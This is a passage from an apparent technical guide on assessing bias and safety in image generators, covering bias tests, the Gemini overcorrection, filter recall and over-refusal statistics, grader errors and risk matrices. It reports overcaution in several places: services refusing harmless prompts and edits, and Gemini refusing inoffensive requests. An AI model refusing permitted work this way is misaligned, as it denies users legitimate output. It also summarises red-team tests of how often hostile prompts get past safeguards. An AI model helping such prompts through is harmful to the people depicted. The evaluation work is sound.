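They devised a method that avoids labels. They first generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and had software sort these into 24 clusters of similar pictures. Then they checked which clusters the pictures of lawyers, cleaners and so on most resembled. The method can detect that a model rarely draws, say, older-looking Black women as lawyers, which separate counts of sex and race would miss. Its weakness is that the clusters come from the models under test. If a model draws every Native American in traditional dress, a Native American lawyer in a suit may end up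 in another cluster.

Software can measure skin tone, so it seems more objective than race, but lighting and make-up affect the measurement. Balestri corrected for lighting but found that blush on the cheeks of generated women probably still made their skin measure as darker. Race and skin tone can also give different impressions of the same pictures. Software classed nearly everyone from both models he tested as white, although the Google model's skin tones were noticeably darker and more varied.

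People's judgements should be the standard, because the harm depends on what viewers see. Software is a cheaper approximation. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) used both. A reasonable plan is to have software label every image and several people label a few hundred, drawn equally from each apparent group. These people should not see the prompt, because someone who knows a picture is meant to show a nurse may be quicker to see a woman. They also need a "can't tell" option.

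### What a head count misses

A service can draw as many women as men and still demean the women in ways that a count of men and women would not detect. In the Stable Diffusion images that Cho and colleagues examined, 35% of the prompts for men produced a suit, compared with 19% of those for women, even though both sets covered the same professions.

Bianchi and colleagues looked at whole scenes. Stable Diffusion produced a shiny new car when they asked for an American man with his car, and a car in bad condition when they asked for an Ethiopian man with his. Adding "wealthy" to a request for an African man with his house put the man in a suit but left the house just as simple. When they asked DALL-E for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the woman seemed to be listening to somebody else in charge. The problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". These examples do not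 establish how often such pictures occur.

An assessor can estimate how often a stereotype appears by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one word. For the disabled woman, the assessor might generate 100 pictures from each prompt and have raters record who is speaking and who sits at the head of the table. Some of the raters should be disabled, because in the Adversarial Nibbler competition, professional raters often missed stereotypes that other people reported.

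*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes a large test of this type on 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Each system received the same request for every combination of 14 ethnic or national terms, two sexes and eight occupations, and produced five images for each. Because the prompt specifies who appears, any remaining difference lies in how the system portrays them. Other prompts left out one of the terms to show what each system does by default. Five images are too few to judge a single combination, such as Korean male nurses, but each system produced 80 images for each ethnic or national term.

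Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, collected people's opinions of images from five models, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, and found that the opinions agreed only partly with the established measures of bias. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that users will find a service fair.

### THUMB cards

The same gap can matter very little or a great deal, depending on where the pictures go. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, propose a way to take this into account when planning a test of gender bias. Their THUMB cards (the name stands for Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias) are one-page forms with five parts:

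- the context in which somebody will use the images
- a scenario, and the form that bias would take in it
- an example of the harm
- the harms that the assessor expects and will test for
- the tests to run

Luna and colleagues filled in three cards, one for each of three risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans uses at the fourth level, unacceptable risk, so that level has no card.

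| Risk level | Use on the card | Recommended testing |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pictures of suspects for the police | All three kinds of test, with full records and repeats using other wordings and random starting points |
| Limited | Pictures for the media and public health campaigns | Head counts first, then tests for deeper associations and for differences in sexualised content or in how well images follow prompts |
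| Minimal | Classroom illustrations and creative work | Head counts, with other tests where there is a particular concern |

The three kinds of test are head counts, comparisons of the numerical encodings that software assigns to images, and checks on how the images perform in use. Comparing encodings can reveal an association, such as one between men and crime, that a head count would miss. A check in use might find that a safety filter flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

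The cards also distinguish five harms, which concern who appears, which roles and traits they have, whether the portrayal is degrading, whether the service works equally well for each gender, and whether the images could affect people's opportunities. Luna and colleagues use the term "representational harm" more narrowly than usual, for only the first.

Suppose the model that drew 92 male engineers also draws men for 92 of 100 suspects when the prompt doesn't specify their sex. This would be a cliché in a comic, but in a police sketch based on a witness who never mentioned the attacker's sex, it could send officers after the wrong person. An assessor who records only the distance would give both uses the same score.

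Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the full method in a real audit. The cards also set no maximum for the gap, so two assessors could fill in identical cards and disagree about whether the service passed. A legal risk level is an imperfect guide to the amount of harm. Classroom pictures count as minimal risk, but millions of children might see them at an age when they are forming ideas about who can be a doctor. The cards are most useful for making an assessor write down why a test suits a use. The risk matrix is the place to weigh a common bias against a rarer but worse harm.

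### When a fix causes a new error

The filtering that removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data also led the model to draw fewer women. OpenAI discovered this by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

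Word counts in the captions, used to measure the cause, showed that filtering had cut mentions of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined mentions. The output for a particular prompt can therefore change drastically even when the average change is small, so an assessor should also compare images generated before and after the filtering.

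OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures the filter had removed too often. If a filter removes half the cats from a collection but three-quarters of the dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. After this correction, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. But the correction only restored the balance of the original data, which already favoured male executives. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and relied more on narrow ones for graphic sexual and hateful images, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women.

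In July 2022 OpenAI added a technique to DALL-E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI wrote that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

That figure is hard to interpret without the percentages behind it. The share of users could have gone from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't measure whether the images matched the world's population, which was OpenAI's goal. A service that put one person from every continent into every picture would probably do very well on the question OpenAI asked.

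Outside evidence on the technique is mixed. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E's pictures of occupations now showed a range of skin tones and both sexes, but other stereotypes remained. Luccioni and colleagues, who began their work in early 2023, found fewer women in DALL-E 2's images than in images from either version of Stable Diffusion. The two teams may have accessed the model in different ways, and the technique may not have applied to both.

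For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT describe more varied people when it rewrote vague prompts. As a side effect, early versions sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none, or gave human features to nonhuman things. The description of one person could also affect how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too.

OpenAI scored several versions of its prompt rewriting on how well they followed its guidelines. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the released version 64.0. The best version, which passed the prompt through a second language model, scored 77.1, but OpenAI chose the simpler one for speed and user experience. OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. This evaluation examined the rewritten text, as did the automated test that OpenAI built from its red team's findings, so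 the images need a separate test.

The best-known failure of this kind was in Google's Gemini app. In February 2024, it responded to requests for Nazi-era German soldiers with images of racially diverse groups, and it added people who weren't white to pictures of the American Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) apologised on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

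Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the problems with Gemini's image generation, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some inoffensive prompts. Chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming" in a note to staff that NPR reviewed (Michigan Public, 2024).

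Measuring bias only on prompts that leave open who should appear would not have caught Gemini's error. Its pictures of engineers might have had a bias score close to zero against any reference that favoured variety, yet the same tuning produced the soldiers. An assessor therefore also needs prompts where historical fact or the user's wording determines who should appear, such as the signing of the Declaration of Independence or a birthday party for two Japanese grandmothers. The score on these prompts is the share of pictures that show the wrong people.

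The provider should run both sets before and after every fix. If the distance for engineers falls from 0.32 to 0.05 but the share of wrong pictures in the second set rises from 1% to 12%, the fix isn't ready. Google would probably have found the soldiers within the first hundred such prompts.

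## Measuring what the safeguards let through

In May 2022 OpenAI knew how many flagged DALL-E 2 images had broken its rules, but not how many forbidden images it had missed. A provider can estimate the share its safeguards miss by generating images from prompts written to produce forbidden ones, identifying which images break its policy, and checking which of those the safeguards would have stopped. OpenAI published detailed counts from such a test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

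### The measures

The usual measures are simple fractions, but they have different denominators, which is the main source of confusion.

| Measure | What the assessor counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Policy-breaking images that one safeguard catches | All policy-breaking images |
| Combined recall | Policy-breaking images that at least one safeguard catches | All policy-breaking images |
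| Incremental detection | Policy-breaking images that one safeguard catches and the others miss | All policy-breaking images |
| Safe-output rate | Images that break no rule, plus policy-breaking images that the safeguards catch | All images generated |
| Precision | Policy-breaking images that a safeguard blocks | All images it blocks |
| Over-refusal | Permitted requests that the service blocks | All permitted requests |

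To score each safeguard separately, assessors have to generate an image even when the prompt filter would have rejected the request. Without that image, they can't tell whether the image filter would have caught it.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI ran 3,112 hostile prompts in the service's instant mode and used an automated grader to decide which images broke the policy. In thinking mode, the model reasons and can use tools before it generates an image. So few images from this mode broke the policy that OpenAI reran the prompts to collect enough violations, which brought the total to 6,944 images.

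| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image filter caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt filter caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the prompt filter caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| At least one filter caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
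| Safe output | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

In instant mode, the prompt filter had an incremental detection of only 8.8%, but it prevented more than two-thirds of the failures that the image filter alone would have allowed. Without the prompt filter, the number of missed images would have risen from 27 to 87. By subtraction, the image filter caught 129 images that the prompt filter missed.

The two filters also make largely different mistakes. In instant mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of the policy-breaking images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If their errors were unrelated, about 20 images would have gotten past both filters, and 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. A second filter would add much less if it tended to fail on the same images as the first.

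Outsiders can't usually produce a table like this. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) relied on the error codes each service returned. The code for filtered content covered both rejected prompts and rejected images. Google's Nano Banana had no such code, so the testers had to treat its "unknown" error as a refusal.

### Why recall and safe output disagree

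Thinking mode had much worse recall than instant mode, 87.5% against 96.1%, and yet its safe-output rate was slightly higher. The rate at which forbidden images get through depends on how many the model produces as well as on how many the filters miss:

failure rate = share of images that break the policy × (1 − combined recall)

For instant mode this is 22.0% × 3.94%, or 0.87%. For thinking mode it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or 0.84%. The filters missed about three times as large a share of forbidden images in thinking mode, but the model produced less than a third as many.

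OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into harmless pictures, which probably also explains the lower recall. Both modes received the same prompts, so if thinking mode had already produced harmless pictures for the blatant ones, the remaining forbidden images would have come from subtler prompts. The fall in the prompt filter's recall, from 77.2% to 47.8%, fits this explanation. The lower recall therefore doesn't show that the filters themselves are worse in thinking mode.

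An assessor should still want both recall and safe output. Thinking mode looks dangerous if judged by recall alone, but safe output doesn't show how much thinking mode relies on the model's own behaviour, which the next update could change. Safe output also makes every service look better than it is, because many hostile prompts fail even without filters. With both filters off, instant mode would still have scored 78.0% and thinking mode 93.3%. The measure also doesn't penalise overblocking, so a service that blocked every request would score 100%.

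The difference between the two failure rates could easily be due to chance. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.60% to 1.26% for instant mode and 0.65% to 1.08% for thinking mode. The difference in recall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the intervals are about 94% to 97% for instant mode and 84% to 90% for thinking mode.

The intervals for thinking mode are too narrow because they were calculated as if all 6,944 images were independent trials. OpenAI ran each prompt about 2.2 times on average, and a prompt that gets past the filters once is more likely to do so again. In the extreme case where every repetition gave the same result, the test would contain only 3,112 independent trials, and the interval for the failure rate would be about 0.57% to 1.22%. The correct interval is narrower than this but wider than the original. OpenAI could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing how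 many different prompts produced the 58 failures.

### Images 2.5 and the changed definitions

In September 2026 OpenAI tested two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and used Images 2.0 as a baseline on the same prompts. This time it sorted each result into one of three outcomes.

| | Harmless image | Blocked | Forbidden image would reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
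| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Recall calculated from these figures can't be compared directly with the 96.1% from April, because OpenAI changed what it counted as caught. In April it counted an image only if the grader had found that it broke the policy. In September it counted prompts that the safeguards blocked, and it doesn't explain whether anyone checked that each would have led to a forbidden image. For Sunburst, dividing 21.9 by 22.99 gives a recall of about 95%, which is too high if some of the blocked prompts would have produced harmless pictures.

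The failure rate has nearly the same definition in both tests, but comparing rates across tests is still unreliable. Images 2.0 failed on 0.87% of prompts in April (in instant mode) and on 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may have used harder prompts, a stricter grader or different safeguard settings. Comparing April's 0.87% with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest that the new model was worse, although it did better than the old one on identical prompts.

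Even that improvement is uncertain. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which ignores the prompts where two models had the same outcome and checks whether the disagreements favour one model. None of the differences in forbidden images were statistically significant, overall or in any category. The models did differ significantly in how often they produced a harmless image instead of needing a block. OpenAI would have needed about 7,000 prompts, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same ones, to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 1.64% to 1.09%.

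The results by category are based on very few images. For extremism, the failure rate fell from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero for both new models. These rates are consistent with a set of 39 prompts on which Images 2.0 failed once. Even with no failures in 39 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. For sexual images, the rates of 2.07% for Images 2.0 and 0.52% for Sunburst are consistent with four failures and one failure in 193 prompts.

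The split between harmless and blocked results is more informative. Sunburst produced a harmless picture for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones, where the safeguards blocked 89.1%. If the filters for sexual content broke down, little else would prevent failures. Prompts about wrongdoing had the highest failure rate, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare.

### The price of blocking

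OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no figure for over-refusal. The company did publish one for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, using two scores called "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse". OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* defines "not_unsafe" as whether the output stayed within OpenAI's policy, and "not_overrefuse" as whether the model complied with a harmless request. An automated grader assigns both. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the error rates below. "Chat refusals" means the chat model can decline to start the image generator.

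| Source of the prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Human testers | Filters and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Program | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Program | Filters and chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Realistic scenarios | Filters and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

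OpenAI's chat refusals reduced unsafe output on the human testers' prompts by 1.6 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. Both changes were larger for violent, abusive or hateful images, where unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful the extra blocked images were, which the scores don't measure. On realistic prompts, chat refusals made little difference to either rate.

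Over-refusal is hard to find with ordinary requests, because services seldom refuse them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, therefore used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that look risky but are harmless, such as a video game scene involving an explosion. They tested five services on 1,800 of these (900 for the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3, which they had to test by hand) and on about as many harmful counterparts. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the service refused or produced a harmless picture.

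| | Refused harmless prompts | Safe response to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

These are older services, and Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the 51.7% figure for ChatGPT is not the share of normal requests it rejected. They report a strong correlation (0.898) between refusing harmless prompts and handling harmful ones safely, and call it a fundamental trade-off. That seems too strong, since the API version of DALL-E 3 beat both FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 on both measures. Some refusals were also misdirected. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones.

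Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by having a language model reword the harmless prompts. For illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. Getting a different picture from the one requested is close to being refused, but a count of refusals won't include it. Thinking mode in Images 2.0 also changes requests, and OpenAI doesn't report how often it changes requests that the policy allows.

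Refusals can distort other measurements too. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. It returned none for 44.0% of the prompts about race, including neutral ones such as a request to show Bangladesh's social environment for women. Its average bias score is therefore based on a different, and probably easier, set of prompts than GPT Image 2's.

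### Edits to uploaded pictures

Uploaded pictures complicate both kinds of error, because a harmless instruction can accompany a harmful picture. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three of the instructions were neutral (such as improving the quality), three would reduce the harm by hiding or anonymising something, and three would increase it.

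Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-image-1-mini refused 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral and the picture unsafe, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests. When the instruction was harmful, refusal rates were almost the same for safe and unsafe pictures, which suggests that both services based their refusals mainly on the text. They also refused about a fifth of the requests to hide the harmful part of an unsafe picture.

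Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it's debatable whether the service should have refused all the neutral edits. A newspaper, for example, may have good reason to brighten a photograph of a massacre. The researchers also recorded only whether the service returned an image, not what the image showed, so the number of edits that went through is not a count of content policy failures. But a test that used only text prompts would have missed this weakness, and the published results for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give separate figures for edits.

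### Small tests and hard images: DALL-E 3

OpenAI's 2023 tests of DALL-E 3 show how easy it is to read too much into a good result. The launch version drew no public figures for 500 artificial prompts, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. (When a test finds no failures, three divided by the number of trials approximates this upper limit.) That is close to the 0.7% that OpenAI found with prompts from real users.

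OpenAI also reported that, of the remaining prompts from real users, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component blocked 29.0%, and the others produced pictures without public figures. The low failure rate therefore came with nearly two-thirds of the prompts being refused or blocked, and OpenAI did not say how many of those could have produced an acceptable picture.

OpenAI built a filter to detect sexual content in finished images. The first version caught 88.9% of the sexual images in a general test set, but only one of the 64 images (1.6%) in a harder set. In many of the hard images, only a small area was offensive. A provider that tested only the general set would have missed this weakness.

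The engineers improved the filter in several steps:

| Change | Share of the 64 hard images caught |
|---|---|
| First version | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 10.9% |
| Correcting wrong labels in the training data | 37.5% |
| More corrected data | 48.4% |
| Training on pictures with a small offensive area | 64.1% |
| Checking three overlapping parts of each image | 78.1% |

The labels were wrong because OpenAI first labelled each training image by its prompt, and a forbidden prompt can produce a harmless picture. To make the pictures with small offensive areas, the engineers pasted part of a sexual image into a harmless one. They also pasted harmless patches into other pictures so that the filter could not just learn to detect pasting.

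Over the same period, the share of harmless images in the general set that the filter wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while its recall there stayed at about 88%. Better training data reduced both kinds of error, which is further evidence that catching more harmful images doesn't always mean blocking more harmless ones. The final 78.1% is a rough figure, with an interval from about 67% to 86%. It is probably also somewhat too high, since OpenAI appears to have compared successive versions on the same 64 images.

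A filter's measured recall also depends on which cultures the test prompts cover. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested filters around five openly available models. On average, 96.3% of harmful prompts that depended on a particular culture passed both the prompt filter and the image filter, compared with about 88% of other harmful prompts. These filters were weak against both kinds of prompt, but a provider that tests only for harms familiar to Americans will overstate its recall for the rest of the world.

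### Moderation tools on 1,500 labelled images

Social networks and small developers that don't have OpenAI's monitor may filter generated images with general moderation tools. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) tested three of these tools. The researchers had a language model turn news captions into five kinds of harmful prompts, then gave these prompts and the original captions to five openly available models with the external filters switched off.

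Eight people then labelled 1,500 of the images, 250 for each kind of prompt and 250 for the original captions, with at least four people rating each image. They rated each type of harm as absent, mild, moderate or extreme, and the researchers counted everything from mild upwards as unsafe. The share of images that contained the intended harm was:

- 89.2% for gore
- 47.6% for sexual content
- 46.0% for hate speech
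- 43.6% for harmful stereotypes
- 34.5% for self-harm

Fewer than 4% of the images generated from the original captions were unsafe in any category. The models therefore produced many unsafe images only when given hostile prompts.

The table shows how well the moderation tools matched the human labels. Recall comes first in each cell, then precision.

| Content | ShieldGemma | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition |
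|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 20.1% / 10.0% | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% |
| Violence and gore | 37.2% / 59.3% | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.5% / 9.4% | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% |
| Hate speech | 56.0% / 22.4% | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% |
| Stereotypes | 31.7% / 9.9% | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% |

OpenAI's tool was almost always right when it flagged sexual content, but it missed about 70% of the sexual images. Precision doesn't measure what a filter misses, and neither did the confirmed flags of May 2022.

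Some of the low figures are easy to improve. Each tool gives an image a score, and the researchers treated a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. OpenAI's tool caught only 14.9% of the self-harm images at that threshold. But it would score a randomly chosen self-harm image higher than a randomly chosen other image about 95% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three tools ranked the images no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help.

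The results for hate speech and stereotypes are less fair to the tools. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tool have no category that matches either one, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. Judging from the percentages, OpenAI's tool flagged roughly 300 images in this comparison, only about ten of which contained hate speech. It presumably flagged most of the others correctly, for violence or sex. Still, someone who relies on these tools has almost no protection against stereotypes.

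Judging each category separately can also make a whole service look worse than it is. Of the images from self-harm prompts, 71.9% contained violence, so a violence filter would probably stop some that the self-harm filter missed. Some of the missed images were also borderline. When the researchers counted mild images as safe, the recall of OpenAI's tool rose from 30.4% to 44.4% for sexual content and from 68.6% to 78.3% for violence.

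The human labels are more reliable for some harms than for others. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among the eight raters was about 0.85 for sexual content and for violence, but only about 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes. All eight were of Greek cultural background, so raters from elsewhere might well have judged hate speech and stereotypes differently.

These recall figures are not comparable with the 87.3% that OpenAI reported for its own image filter, because the images, rules and tools were all different.

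### Errors by automated graders

People labelled the images in the October study, whereas OpenAI used an automated grader for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Automation makes large tests practical, but the grader's errors can easily be larger than the quantity it measures.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three automated classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. The classifiers matched the human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic labels matched the majority of three human raters on 81% of images. OpenAI's grader is probably much better than these, but even a 5% error rate would be several times the roughly 1% failure rate that OpenAI reports.

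Overall agreement with human labels is a poor way to judge a grader. In the October study, OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with people about sexual content on roughly 91% of the images but missed most of the sexual ones, because every harmless image it passed counted as agreement. A provider should instead report its grader's recall and precision against human labels.

For the April test, OpenAI had the grader judge each image ten times and used the consensus. This protects well against random errors. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of the ten would be wrong only about once in 7,000 images. But OpenAI doesn't define "consensus". If OpenAI required all ten judgements to agree that an image broke the policy, a grader that recognised violations 95% of the time would count only 60% of them.

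Grading an image repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three openly available models that interpret images, using 60 pairs of a safe and an unsafe image. One of them, InternVL3, judged 39 of the unsafe images to be safe. In 30 of those cases, it had correctly answered a question about what the image showed, so it had recognised the content but misjudged its safety. Ten more votes from the same model would probably not fix that.

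The worst case is that the grader and the filters make the same mistakes. In instant mode, the grader passed 2,427 of the 3,112 images as harmless. Suppose that 1% of those, or 24 images, actually broke the policy. If the filters caught them at the usual 96.1%, only about one more forbidden image would reach users. If the filters missed the same images as the grader, all 24 would reach users, and the true number of failures would be 51 instead of 27. OpenAI uses reasoning models for both grading and filtering, so some overlap in their errors is likely.

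The grader may also have wrongly flagged acceptable images. If it did so for ten of the 27, the filters correctly let those ten through and the real failure rate was about 0.55%. In an afternoon, people could check all 85 missed images from both modes and a random sample of several hundred that the grader passed. OpenAI reports no such check in its card, though it warned in September that automated labels may contain errors.

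### From hostile prompts to ordinary use

The failure rates for Images 2.0 and 2.5 are rates per hostile prompt. The rate in ordinary use has two parts:

failures per image = h × a + (1 − h) × b

Here h is the share of prompts that are hostile, a is the failure rate on hostile prompts, and b is the failure rate on all other prompts. OpenAI's tests estimate only a. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is hostile and that a is 0.87%. Hostile prompts then cause about nine failures per million images. If the other prompts fail once in 100,000, they add another ten. Halving a would therefore reduce total failures by only about a quarter.

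The 6.8% failure rate on GPT-4o's realistic prompts needs similar care because it probably doesn't apply to all traffic. If it did, about one picture in 15 would break the rules, which is hard to believe. OpenAI chose those prompts from across its safety categories, so they probably resemble the sensitive part of everyday use rather than requests for birthday cards and logos.

However, the published rates understate the risk from a determined user because they apply to a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 35% chance of getting at least one forbidden image, and someone who tried 100 times would have a 58% chance. People can also learn from failed attempts, which tests with a fixed list of prompts don't measure, although a provider may suspend their accounts before they make that many attempts.

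## Rating severity and likelihood in a risk matrix

A test of the safeguards counts a missed company logo and a missed sexual image of a real person as one failure each. To decide which problem to fix first, a provider also has to judge how bad each harm is. The usual tool for this is a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The assessor chooses a severity level and a likelihood level for each harm, then reads the rating from the cell where the two meet.

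This takes minutes once the levels exist. Defining them is the hard part, and it largely determines the results.

### Severity levels

Most severity scales come from other fields. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts one from Britain's National Health Service that ties each level to something a hospital can observe. For example, an injury is of low severity if it adds one to three days to a patient's stay, and of high severity if it adds more than 15. Harms from generated images seldom lead to hospital stays, but an assessor can still tie each level to something observable.

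*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a severity scale for AI with four categories: minor, major, critical and catastrophic. These are hard to apply to pictures. "Injury" to a few individuals is major, while "direct harm" is catastrophic, alongside death, so a sexualised picture of a real person could go in either category. Discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm is critical, so a stereotyped picture could rank above or below the sexualised one, depending on who does the rating.

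The scale below is an invented one for an image service.

| Level | Effect on one person | Can it be undone? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Offence or irritation that passes within a day | Yes | A request for a surgeon produces yet another man |
| 2. Minor | Distress or loss that lasts for days | Yes, with little effort | A mocking picture of a colleague, soon deleted |
| 3. Moderate | Distress or loss that lasts for weeks or months | Mostly, with other people's help | A forged receipt costs a shopkeeper a month's profit |
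| 4. Serious | Lasting damage to health, reputation or income | Only partly | A sexualised picture of a real adult circulates |
| 5. Extreme | Death or permanent disability | No | A fake evacuation map sends someone into a wildfire |

These levels reflect how intense and how reversible the harm is. To account for the number of victims, the assessor treats each level as 100 times as bad as the one below, so an image that harms more than 100 people moves up one level, and an image that harms more than 10,000 moves up two.

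The assessor should rate how severely a picture would affect the people likely to appear in it or see it, who may be more vulnerable than the average adult. A mocking picture that embarrasses a manager for an afternoon might keep a 13-year-old away from school for weeks.

Severity ratings taken from a chatbot assessment may be too low for an image generator. Rauh and colleagues point to evidence that people remember images better than text, which could make violent or sexual content more harmful as a picture than as a description.

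### Likelihood levels

Words such as "rare" and "frequent" are poor labels for likelihood because people interpret them differently. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from a car safety standard, where one level means a few times a year and the next means once a month or more often. Something that happens six times a year could belong to either. Numeric ranges with clear boundaries avoid this problem.

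The boundaries also have to cover an enormous range. Vatanpour and colleagues used levels that each covered a factor of ten, because their frequencies ranged over about six orders of magnitude. For an image service, a factor of 100 keeps the number of levels down to five:

1. less than once a year
2. 1 to 100 times a year
3. 100 to 10,000 times a year
4. 10,000 to 1 million times a year
5. more than 1 million times a year

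A rating based on harms per year can rise when traffic grows, even if the filters work as well as before. This increase is appropriate because more people are being harmed. A rate per image is better for comparing the safeguards of services of different sizes.

### Two harms in one matrix

Suppose that a hypothetical service generates 2 million images a day, one per request.

Some prompts describe a person's role without specifying their identity. Suppose these prompts produce 4% of the images and, according to a bias test, 60% of those images show a stereotype. The service then produces 2,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 48,000 stereotyped portrayals a day, or about 17.5 million a year.

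Users try to make a sexualised image of a real person in one of every 50,000 requests, or 40 times a day. A test of the safeguards suggests that 1% of these attempts succeed. That would give 0.4 images a day, or 146 a year.

The stereotypes have negligible severity if the assessor rates each picture separately, and the sexualised images are serious.

| Times a year | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Extreme |
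|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | Medium (**stereotypes**) | High | High | Very high | Very high |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Medium | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| 100 to 10,000 | Low | Medium | Medium | High (**sexualised images**) | High |
| 1 to 100 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Under 1 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Moving up one level on either axis multiplies the expected harm by 100. Cells on the same diagonal, from top left to bottom right, therefore have about the same expected harm and the same rating.

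Many organisations mistakenly multiply the level numbers instead. Wolters Kluwer criticises British aviation guidance for apparently doing this, because the numbers only show the order of the levels. In the matrix above, multiplying gives extreme harm at the second likelihood level a score of 5 × 2 = 10 and serious harm at the third a score of 4 × 3 = 12, although the two are equal on the scale.

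### How the severity scale decides the ranking

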